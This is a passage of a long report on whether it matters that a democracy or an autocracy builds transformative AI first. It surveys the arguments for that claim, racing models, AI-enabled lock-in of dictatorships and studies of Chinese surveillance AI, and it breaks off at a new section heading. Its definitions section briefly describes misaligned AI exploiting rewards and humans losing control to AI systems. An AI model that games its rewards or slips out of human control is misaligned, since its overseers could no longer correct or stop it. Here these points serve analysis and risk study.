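# Does it matter whether a democracy or an autocracy gets transformative AI first?

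## The claim and the terms it uses

Many arguments about AI strategy rest on the claim that it matters greatly to the whole world whether a democracy or an autocracy gets transformative AI first. Company executives, American officials and AI risk researchers have all relied on this claim, usually with the United States and China in mind. They have used it to support very different policies, including limits on chip sales, a government crash programme, lighter safety regulation and, lately, a slowdown of a carefully chosen size.

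Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) contains a typical use of the claim. It says the success of the transition to transformative AI "depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first". Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models, so it is itself a competitor. The paper calls for tighter export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad), action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic thought these steps might give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

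The regime claim is the idea that it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy gets transformative AI first. Getting from "AI will be powerful" to "so it matters who rules the country that builds it" takes several steps, and people who reject the claim reject different steps.

### The terms

Regime type is the way a state governs. In this report it mainly means whether free elections can remove the state's rulers and whether courts, a legislature and a free press can check them. Political scientists often use more than two categories, and Our World in Data (2026) publishes a scheme with four. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose either the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections. In an electoral autocracy they can, but they lack some of the freedoms, such as freedom of speech or association, that would make the vote fair. An electoral democracy holds meaningful,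 free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effects, as AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at human level. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires most cognitive tasks, done at least as well as the most competent humans do them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires all of them, plus the capacity to pursue complex goals autonomously over long periods. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.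 Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

People often use these terms interchangeably. This mostly does little harm to the regime claim, which depends on whether the AI is capable enough to give its owner great power, whatever it is called.

The extreme case of such power is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". An ordinary lead is only the gap between one side's best AI and the other's, which people usually measure in months. A country could stay six months ahead for years without being able to overpower anyone.

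Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers train many systems by rewarding them for good results, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can also see what a system does far more easily than why it does it. Loss of control is the outcome in which no human government or group can correct or stop the AI systems that hold power. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, though people can switch off a misaligned system if it is weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another way to lose control, in which every system does what its users ask, but competition still pushes people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer influence society.

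Lock-in means a political order or a set of values becoming permanent, or nearly so. Anthropic uses the phrase in a weaker, everyday sense when it writes of the chance to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, meaning to secure the lead, which doesn't imply permanence.

### Six premises

Set out in full, the case runs like this:

1. AI will bring very large power.
2. Being first, even by months, lets a state turn a lead into lasting power.
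3. The winning state will control its AI.
4. The state's regime type will shape how it uses the power.
5. The result will be hard to reverse.
6. Trying to win changes who wins, at an acceptable cost.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that AI able to do most labour, including research, would speed up economic and technological progress enormously, and that a state can turn economic and technological superiority into military superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists military applications that people in this debate expect, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, massive coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

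All of that could happen without changing the ranking of states if they all got the same capabilities at about the same time. Premise 2 rules this out. The usual argument for it is that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the side with the better AI improves its AI faster, and this feedback loop widens a small gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the more mundane possibility that a country at the frontier could use a temporary advantage to buy up semiconductor materials, rare earths or sites for power generation before others see what they are worth.

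The value of a lead of a few months depends on how large a gap in capability dominance requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum contrast two possibilities, using numbered levels of capability. In the first, there is some level N at which AI dominates everyone still at level N−1, so arriving slightly earlier is enough. In the second, dominance requires a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and a few months matter only if progress is fast enough to open that gap in the time. They also differ from Anthropic over the word "race". They think a race needs a finish line and take decisive strategic advantage to be that line. Anthropic warns that the word wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Anthropic's version of premise 2 is therefore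 weaker than the one about world domination, though it leads to a similar worry.

Premise 3, which often goes unstated, assumes both that the AI does what its operators intend and that the operators answer to the state. If the premise fails because the AI escapes everyone's control, no state is using the power, and regime type can matter only by having made the escape more or less likely.

Premise 4 contains the argument's political claim. In Anthropic's wording, the political systems in which people create the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. As a comparison, the premise is that a liberal democracy with overwhelming power would be less likely to abuse it than an autocracy would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, on this view, such a democracy might either leave other countries largely alone or spread and entrench liberal democracy. People who accept the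 premise do not always say which of these quite different futures they expect.

Transformative AI could also make power permanent. Rulers have always needed other people, who can refuse to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a dictator currently depends on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need them if AI that obeyed the dictator could do the same jobs. A state with a decisive advantage over others could make its position permanent by shutting down every rival AI programme by force or threat. Lock-in could also happen without an autocracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the possibility that reckless development by anyone fixes some set of values in place and leaves the world permanently worse than it could have been.

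The broad camps in the debate divide over the first three premises. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept all three premises. Those of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast and drastic progress but think humanity will lose control of the resulting AI. Those of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without letting one actor prevail over the rest. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge across these doctrines.

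### The regime claim and a policy of racing

The regime claim requires only premises 1 to 5. They support a conclusion about how much depends on who wins, but not about what anyone should do. Someone could accept all five and still think that the supply of chips has already settled the outcome, or that any attempt to go faster would do more harm than an autocratic victory.

The claim supports a policy of racing only if premise 6 also holds, which requires that the effort make a difference to who wins and that this difference be worth the money spent, the risk of war and the risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor is racing when its decisions about advanced AI are driven primarily by the goal of reaching AGI before others. They derive two priorities from this definition: avoiding anything that slows the actor's own development, and trying to slow its competitors'.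 The "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024 would be racing in this sense. Export controls serve only the second priority, and a government could adopt them while regulating its own companies strictly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present its supporters' reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers show how good each result is for each side, with A's listed first. It matters only which numbers are higher, not by how much.

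| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Nothing in the table depends on regime type, so two democracies that feared each other would face the same payoffs. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, doesn't depend on any view about democracy either. A state can therefore race out of national self-interest alone. The argument needs premise 4 to turn that self-interest into a reason that people in third countries might share.

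It is also possible to hold the regime claim and favour slowing down. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He still holds the regime claim, and writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that Stefan Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?* Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead allows.

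### Better, how much better, and what to do

People often conflate three questions: whether a democratic win would be better than an autocratic one, by how much, and what anyone should do about it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the single greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. This is a very strong claim about the second question, because it ranks a Chinese victory above every other risk of AI. Transformer reports in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that he made the claim in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, which is a position on the third question.

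Two people can agree on how much better a democratic win would be than an autocratic one and still disagree about whether to race for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of a democratic win by ten percentage points and the chance of losing control of the AI by two. Racing then roughly breaks even if the harm from losing control, measured against a typical future in which some state stays in charge, is five times the harm from an autocratic win, measured against a democratic one. On these figures, someone who thinks the ratio is fifty, perhaps because they expect loss of control to mean extinction, should oppose racing, while someone who thinks the two harms are about equal should support it.

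Calling an outcome "better" also requires specifying for whom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the case based on national self-interest from the moral case. In the first, an American government should ask what a Chinese victory would do to America. The second requires one side's victory to be much better for the world. The claim about regimes belongs with the moral case.

### Why "democracy" and "autocracy" usually mean two countries

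In nearly all of this literature, "a democracy" means the United States, sometimes with its allies, and "an autocracy" means China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A practical reason is that companies in these two countries are far ahead of everyone else in building frontier models, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its focus on the CCP, calling China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI.

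Still, substituting the United States and China for "a democracy" and "an autocracy" changes what one has to show. Evidence for a claim about regime types could come from the conduct of many states over a long time. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. The United States and China each have their own leaders, alliances and records, and either might behave unlike the average of its type. Evidence about regime types supports a claim about these two countries only to the extent that they are typical.

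Countries also change category. The same researchers, at the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, class China as a closed autocracy, and for 2025 they downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy after rating it a liberal democracy for over 50 years. Freedom House, which uses a different method, lowered the American score by three points to 81 out of 100 but still rates the country Free. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* points out that scholars dispute such ratings. The regime claim, though, depends on what kind of regime a country has when transformative AI arrives and afterwards, and we can't know that in advance just from which country it is.

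The labels "democracy" and "autocracy" become even less precise when the democratic side is a coalition, as in the "entente" of democracies that Amodei has proposed. Many people would consider India an obvious candidate, but V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. Companies also train the leading models in both the United States and China, so saying that a democracy "gets" transformative AI first may mean only that a firm under its laws does. That leaves open how much say its government, let alone its voters, would have over the result.

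## Who wins, in writing on AI risk, 1986–2023

Writers on advanced technology asked who should get it first long before the United States and China became the usual example. K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) contains most of the regime claim. It is mainly about nanotechnology, especially "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected advanced AI to help engineers develop assemblers faster, and thought both technologies could give a state sudden military superiority.

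### Drexler's leading force

Drexler called whoever developed assemblers first the "leading force", and expected one government or a group of governments to control it. During the Cold War a country could fall several years behind and still keep a rough military balance, but with replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Assemblers copy themselves, so they could become abundant within days, and engineers could design weapons in advance and build them as soon as the first assembler worked. He thought AI systems that build better AI systems could produce a similar jump.

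He cared about regime type because states have always needed people's labour, and a state with assemblers and advanced AI would not. For a democracy, this would mostly mean no longer having to use people as bureaucrats or taxpayers. A totalitarian state might kill the people it no longer needed. Such states had killed millions of their citizens in the twentieth century, when labour was still valuable and genocide was difficult to organise. He concluded that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead".

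Drexler considered several ways to avoid a race and rejected them. He argued that a popular movement can stop research only where the people hold power, so a ban in the democracies would give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would need a line between ordinary computing and AI, and he saw no natural place to draw one. Inspectors could also never be sure that no hidden laboratory was close to a breakthrough. An all-out secret programme might provoke the Soviet Union to attack while it still could. He thought joint development with the Soviets was more practical than it sounded, but it could leave both sides ready to attack, with each safer if it attacked first.

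He therefore wanted the "cooperating democracies", which were already ahead in software and biotechnology, to keep a lead large enough to let them be careful. "If we felt we might lose the race, we might well panic," he warned. They would use the time to build automated defences against dangerous replicators. They would also work as openly as possible and invite the Soviets to take part. Drexler wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, but he also expected the leading force to use its strength to stop opponents from catching up, which would probably not have reassured Soviet leaders.

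He thought the democracies could be trusted. They already had the weapons to destroy continents, and people could live with this because democratic governments were fairly tame and stable. He expected them to fail more through sloth and incompetence than through malice, and he wanted checks and balances and public scrutiny for whatever institutions managed the new technology. But these democracies had a nuclear-armed rival, so their record is weaker evidence of how a democracy would behave if nobody could resist it.

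The economist Robin Hanson attacked a different part of the argument in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that Drexler gave no reason to expect nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, except that mature nanotechnology could do many things quickly. Jet planes can now circle the world fast, but this never meant that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. If the early versions of a technology are slow and limited, rivals have time to copy them.

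Fear of a race also did not depend on having an autocratic rival. The chapter *Policy and Prospects* in *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a race scenario in which all the leading powers are democracies. Japan leads, Europe watches its progress with hostility, and the United States trails but gains speed. Military strategists on all sides then start playing nanotechnology war games and come away shaken.

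### Bostrom's singleton

If a leading force did stop everyone else from catching up, the world would have a single highest authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named this kind of world order a singleton. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. The definition does not depend on regime type, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom even counted a moral code that enough people adopted and enforced on one another.

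Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he saw advantages in a good one. It could end arms races, which independent states may be unable to do. It could also prevent a state that made a breakthrough in AI from using it to harm everybody else or take most of the world's resources. A state with such a breakthrough might become a singleton itself, but Bostrom pointed out that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more equally. Someone who fears an autocratic victory could therefore work toward creating a good singleton first, instead of trying to win.

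The disadvantage of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. Bostrom noted that none of this would help under a bad singleton, which might remain stable for ever if its surveillance and other security technologies were good enough.

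### A model of racing teams

Bostrom later worked with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman on a mathematical model of the race to such a victory. In their paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

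Each team values the possible results as follows:

| Result | Value to the team |
|---|---|
| It builds a successful AI | 1 |
| A rival builds a successful AI | 1 − *e* |
| Anyone's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The number *e* measures "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

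The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But with *n* evenly matched teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*. This gives

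*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. Enmity is in the denominator because it makes winning more valuable without making a team's own precautions any more valuable. The higher it is, the more risk a team will accept for the same improvement in its chances.

With two teams and μ at 0.5, cutting corners can make more difference than being good at AI. If enmity is 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5/(0.5 × 2) = 0.5. If one team then reduced its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by two percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 (safety times enmity), so the team would gain 0.005. It would also lose 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from the extra danger in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it has no reason to cut further. If enmity were 1, the same cut would gain the team 0.01 and still lose it only 0.005, so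 both teams would keep cutting until safety reached 0.25.

| Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

Both teams would do better by being careful, even if they hate each other. At an enmity of 1, racing gives each team an expected value of 0.125 (half the chance that the winner's AI works). If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. Neither team can achieve this alone, because a team that takes full precautions will lose to a rival that takes few.

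In this example, more information makes disaster more likely. With enmity at 1, the chance rises from 75% to about 83%, whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the more capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity. This is a formal version of Drexler's hope for a comfortable lead, but the same lead allows less caution when the rivals fear each other more. A lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and only 0.2 when enmity is 1.

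The regime claim is a reason for setting enmity high. Someone who expects a rival's safe, successful AI to produce a global dictatorship has a strong reason to take risks to beat it, while someone who expects it to produce a good world has little. Expecting a dictatorship lowers safety in the model even if the expectation is correct, because teams respond to how bad they think losing would be. The model can't represent a race in which only the democratic side has this reason, because Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. The numbers in the two-team example are invented, so 75% is not an estimate of any real danger.

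"Racing to the Precipice" suggests lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies and discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and merging rival projects. Some of these would change the stakes as well as people's feelings, because a state with a guaranteed share in its rival's AI has less to lose from coming second. Merging projects would also reduce the number of competitors, which usually makes the race safer. In the no-information example, the chance of disaster rises to 90% with five teams instead of two and enmity still at 1.

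### How AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Enmity close to 1 means thinking that a rival's success would be about as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, this is hard to believe of an ordinary dictatorship, which eventually ends, but easier to believe of a permanent one. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential risk. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that humanity would survive, but later generations would lose the possibility of a good future.

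In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan studied what has stopped totalitarian regimes from lasting. In 80,000 Hours' summary, foreign armies defeated some of them, and others became less totalitarian after new leaders took over. Caplan thought these causes were connected. In a passage from his draft that Econlib (2005) published, he wrote that totalitarian rulers need successors who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders see the outside world, which demoralises them, or fall dangerously behind. He concluded that the great dangers were technology that solves the succession problem and political movement towards world government.

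Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examined how AGI would affect these and other sources of instability. They argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but did not claim that anyone would build them. They assumed that AI could do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that people could eventually make it reliably loyal.

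**Succession.** A new leader may want something different from the old one, and Caplan considered this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine that stopped ageing would perhaps not help a dictator very much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. AI could go further and preserve the ruler's wishes. An AI system that had learned them in detail, or a digital copy of the ruler's brain, could exist in many places and never age. For difficult decisions, the regime could start up fresh copies of the original, whose values later experience could not have changed.

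**Defection by enforcers.** Soldiers and police can stage a coup, or stand aside while others do. Loyal AI systems could replace them. The regime could test copies of each system in simulated crises, inspect its internal workings for signs of disloyalty, and regularly reset it to a trusted version. All of this depends on solving the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues thought this would be easier for a regime that already dominated the world, since human-level AI would be enough and the regime could use slow, expensive methods without losing ground to a competitor. If nobody solved alignment in time, they expected misaligned AI to rule instead.

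**Revolt.** Strikes would lose their force once AI did every essential job. People could then threaten the regime only by attacking it, and AI could watch for that. Finnveden and colleagues considered the extreme case of a separate AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips that could probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, and they expected this price to fall a great deal. They doubted that a regime would need to go so far, since it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or from leaving for parts of space it did not control.

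**Outside rivals.** Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because it lost a war. Foreign countries can also undermine a regime just by being visibly richer and happier, as Caplan thought they did in the Soviet Union. AI removes both threats only if it leaves one power in control of the world, through a decisive strategic advantage or an agreement to form a single government.

Who gets AI first therefore matters most for the part of the problem involving outside rivals. A dictatorship that came second could still automate its police, watch everyone, and preserve its founder's wishes, unless the winner intervened. A democratic victory would prevent the dictatorship from ruling the world, which is a major benefit, but would not by itself free the dictatorship's citizens. Caplan's warning about world government also applies to a democratic winner. If a democracy dominated the world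 and later became a dictatorship, no free country would be left to defeat it or set a better example.

The same technology could protect good institutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggested making a political order stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting and moral reflection. For someone who accepts the regime claim, this means there is more to gain if a democracy gets the technology first and more to lose if an autocracy does.

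### Competition and caution

By 2021 American policy documents were describing AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was concerned about how much attention such contests would attract. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he contrasted two frames for thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is which governments or companies benefit first from the resulting explosion in productivity. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing the technology too quickly or recklessly, and people may need to coordinate, possibly worldwide, to reduce the pressure to race. Concern about whether a democracy or an autocracy gets the technology first belongs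 to the competition frame, as do worries about particular companies or leaders.

Karnofsky thought the competition and caution frames both had merit, but worried that people would lean too far towards competition because it offers immediate work, such as speeding up a favoured country's or company's AI, that can be exciting and well paid. He thought caution was less exciting and the dangers it addresses harder to picture. He also thought that people get more worked up about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about avoiding a mistake that would hurt everyone, and that they would be too confident about who the good guys were.

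These reasons concern what attracts people to the competition frame, and people drawn to it for bad reasons could still be right. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was how difficult alignment would be. If it is easy, the winner will probably control its AI, so who wins matters a lot, but if it is very hard, rushing to win may leave nobody in control.

### When a technology is a race

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questioned whether there was anything to win. He was answering people who opposed delaying AI on the grounds that China might win. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity and Henry Ford from cars, but neither technology let its pioneers rule anyone, and all developed countries now have both. Computers followed the same pattern. If AI is a normal technology, even one as important as these, a country that falls behind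 can copy the leader.

Alexander recognised exceptions among military technologies, especially nuclear weapons. A country either had an atomic bomb or it didn't, and America's brief monopoly was enough to win the Second World War. Most weapons are less decisive. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were only slightly worse. He thought AI would usually resemble the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI.

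Alexander thought AI would be a true race only in a "hard takeoff", where a system passes some threshold and then improves itself extremely quickly. China might go overnight from being six months ahead to having fusion power and starships. But he thought alignment would also be most difficult in a hard takeoff, because nobody would have time to correct the AI at one level before it had moved far beyond it. He accused many people of inconsistency, because they dismissed alignment on the grounds that AI was just another technology, then refused to spend time on it on the grounds that losing the race would be a catastrophe.

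This is a good objection to anyone who really holds both views, but a weaker one to people who expect something in between. AI research might speed up over months or a few years, which could be fast enough to turn a small lead into military dominance and slow enough for engineers to keep correcting the systems. The comparisons to electricity and cars may also be too reassuring. Finnveden and colleagues mention Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and then rearmed. Countries that industrialised early gained power over those that had not, even though the technology later spread.

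Alexander went further and doubted that the winner's identity would matter much even if one side won a hard takeoff with an AI that obeyed it. He thought Xi Jinping had put Uighurs in camps out of fear of a revolt, and that a ruler with such an AI would have no revolts to fear. He also expected so much wealth that most present political disputes would no longer matter. The winner would need only enough decency not to ruin things, and he thought Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met this low standard. He did not think choosing among them was worth reducing humanity's chance of survival.

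Drexler had started from the same idea, a ruler who no longer needs or fears anyone, but he expected a totalitarian state in that position to get rid of people, while Alexander expected its ruler to have no reason to hurt them. The outcome then depends on what the ruler wants once there is no practical reason for either cruelty or restraint. Past behaviour is an uncertain guide to this, because every past ruler has had enemies to fear and subjects to depend on. Alexander's low standard is also easier to accept if people can still correct the winner's mistakes, since a ruler who wished nobody harm could still make a narrow or mistaken idea of the good life permanent.

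## Democracy against autocracy in US national security policy, 2017–2022

AI became a national security issue in Washington largely without help from the people who worried about singletons and permanent dictatorships. Between 2017 and 2022, American officials and their advisers were thinking about China's police cameras, telecoms exports and armed forces, and about technology that already existed or soon would. They still reached something close to the claim that it matters whether a democracy or an autocracy gets transformative AI first.

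### A Chinese plan and a Russian remark

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world leader in AI and the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists two interim goals, which were to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to lead the world in some technologies by 2025. The plan also aimed to expand the core AI industry from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. The council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a first-mover advantage, but it admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

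Foreign readers had reasons to worry about more than lost sales. The council expected AI to detect changes in group psychology early and to play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". It wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results with each other. It also discussed dangers including unemployment, invasions of privacy and trouble in international relations, and asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

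Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits this remark with moving AI from laboratories and the Pentagon's basement to the forefront of international politics. Taken literally, the remark was a prediction that any leader in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whatever its regime type. Americans mostly remembered the sentence about ruling the world, but Putin also warned against letting anyone gain a monopoly, according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017).

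### Why AI might favour dictators

The term "digital authoritarianism", meaning a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its people, spread soon afterwards. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), trace the idea through reports by campaign groups and think tanks from 2018 onwards, a Senate committee report in 2020, and a *Washington Post* editorial that year accusing the CCP of exporting such tools to "build a world in its image". In 2017 the CCP announced that it had completed a network of 176 million surveillance cameras in China, and it planned to have 626 million by 2020. But Carter and Carter found virtually no quantitative evidence behind the growing consensus that Chinese exports were spreading repression.

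In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A dictatorship gathers information and power in one place, while a democracy spreads them among many people and institutions. With twentieth-century technology, nobody could process all the information that reached the centre, so central planners made bad decisions, which was one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Harari thought AI could make it possible to process that information centrally. Machine learning also works better with more data, so a state that ignored privacy and collected everything about a billion people would end up with much better algorithms than one with partial information about a million. In his example, a government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their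 medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research.

One of Harari's examples counts against the part of this argument about data. He described how Google's AlphaZero program beat a champion chess program after practising for four hours against itself, without using any records of human games. Surveillance data should help most with recognising faces or predicting what people will do. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) gives a more cautious version of the theory, in which autocracy usually harms innovation by stifling creativity, but data from government surveillance could partly make up for this in AI research.

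Harari expected AI to change which kind of government works best. He did not claim that the world's future depended on which country got AI first, and he noted that several democracies were building surveillance systems of their own. If he was right, getting AI first would not protect a democracy for long, because it would face the same pressure to centralise as every other country. He also dismissed the fear that AI would turn on people, writing that we should worry because AI "will probably always obey its human masters". This assumes premise 3 of the regime claim, that the winner will control its AI.

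### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy came later, in *AI-tocracy* (2023). Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

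Local officials bought AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, security agencies' purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small, early sign of the state Drexler feared, one that needs fewer people to keep order.

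It is harder to tell whether the AI worked, because police buy most of it where they expect the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police cannot control. On days when people elsewhere in China are protesting, local conditions such as thunder affect whether anyone turns out. The economists compared how much unrest similar weather produced in prefectures with different amounts of police AI.

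Good protest weather brought about a quarter fewer extra protests in places with one standard deviation more police AI than average. Cameras alone didn't change the effect of the weather, but cameras and AI together reduced it by half or more. AI that hospitals, banks and schools had bought made no clear difference, so the explanation probably isn't just that prefectures with modern, competent governments have fewer protests.

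The estimate is not very precise. In the basic comparison it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passes once the economists control for population. They also couldn't assign AI to prefectures at random, so places that bought a lot of it may have become more repressive in other ways, though the finding held when they controlled for police hiring. They relied on news reports from a country that censors its media, but got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

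*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a more recent conference paper from August 2026, agrees with them using different data. It located cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with 136,330 protests. Cities whose governments had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves discouraged protest only within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, and had no reliable effect on a city's total. The researchers think facial recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. The findings are associations, so other differences between the cities could explain them.

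Beraja and colleagues also studied whether repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50%. Many of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts plausibly helped by giving companies access to huge amounts of video, which they could use to train other products. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

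This is evidence against the belief that autocracies can't innovate, at least in a field where the state is an eager buyer. It doesn't show that autocracy is good for AI research in general. Beraja and colleagues counted software releases, which they describe as mostly small inventions, and they could not check whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI. They also did not think that China's political stability came mainly from AI, or that its AI industry came mainly from repression.

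### Surveillance for export

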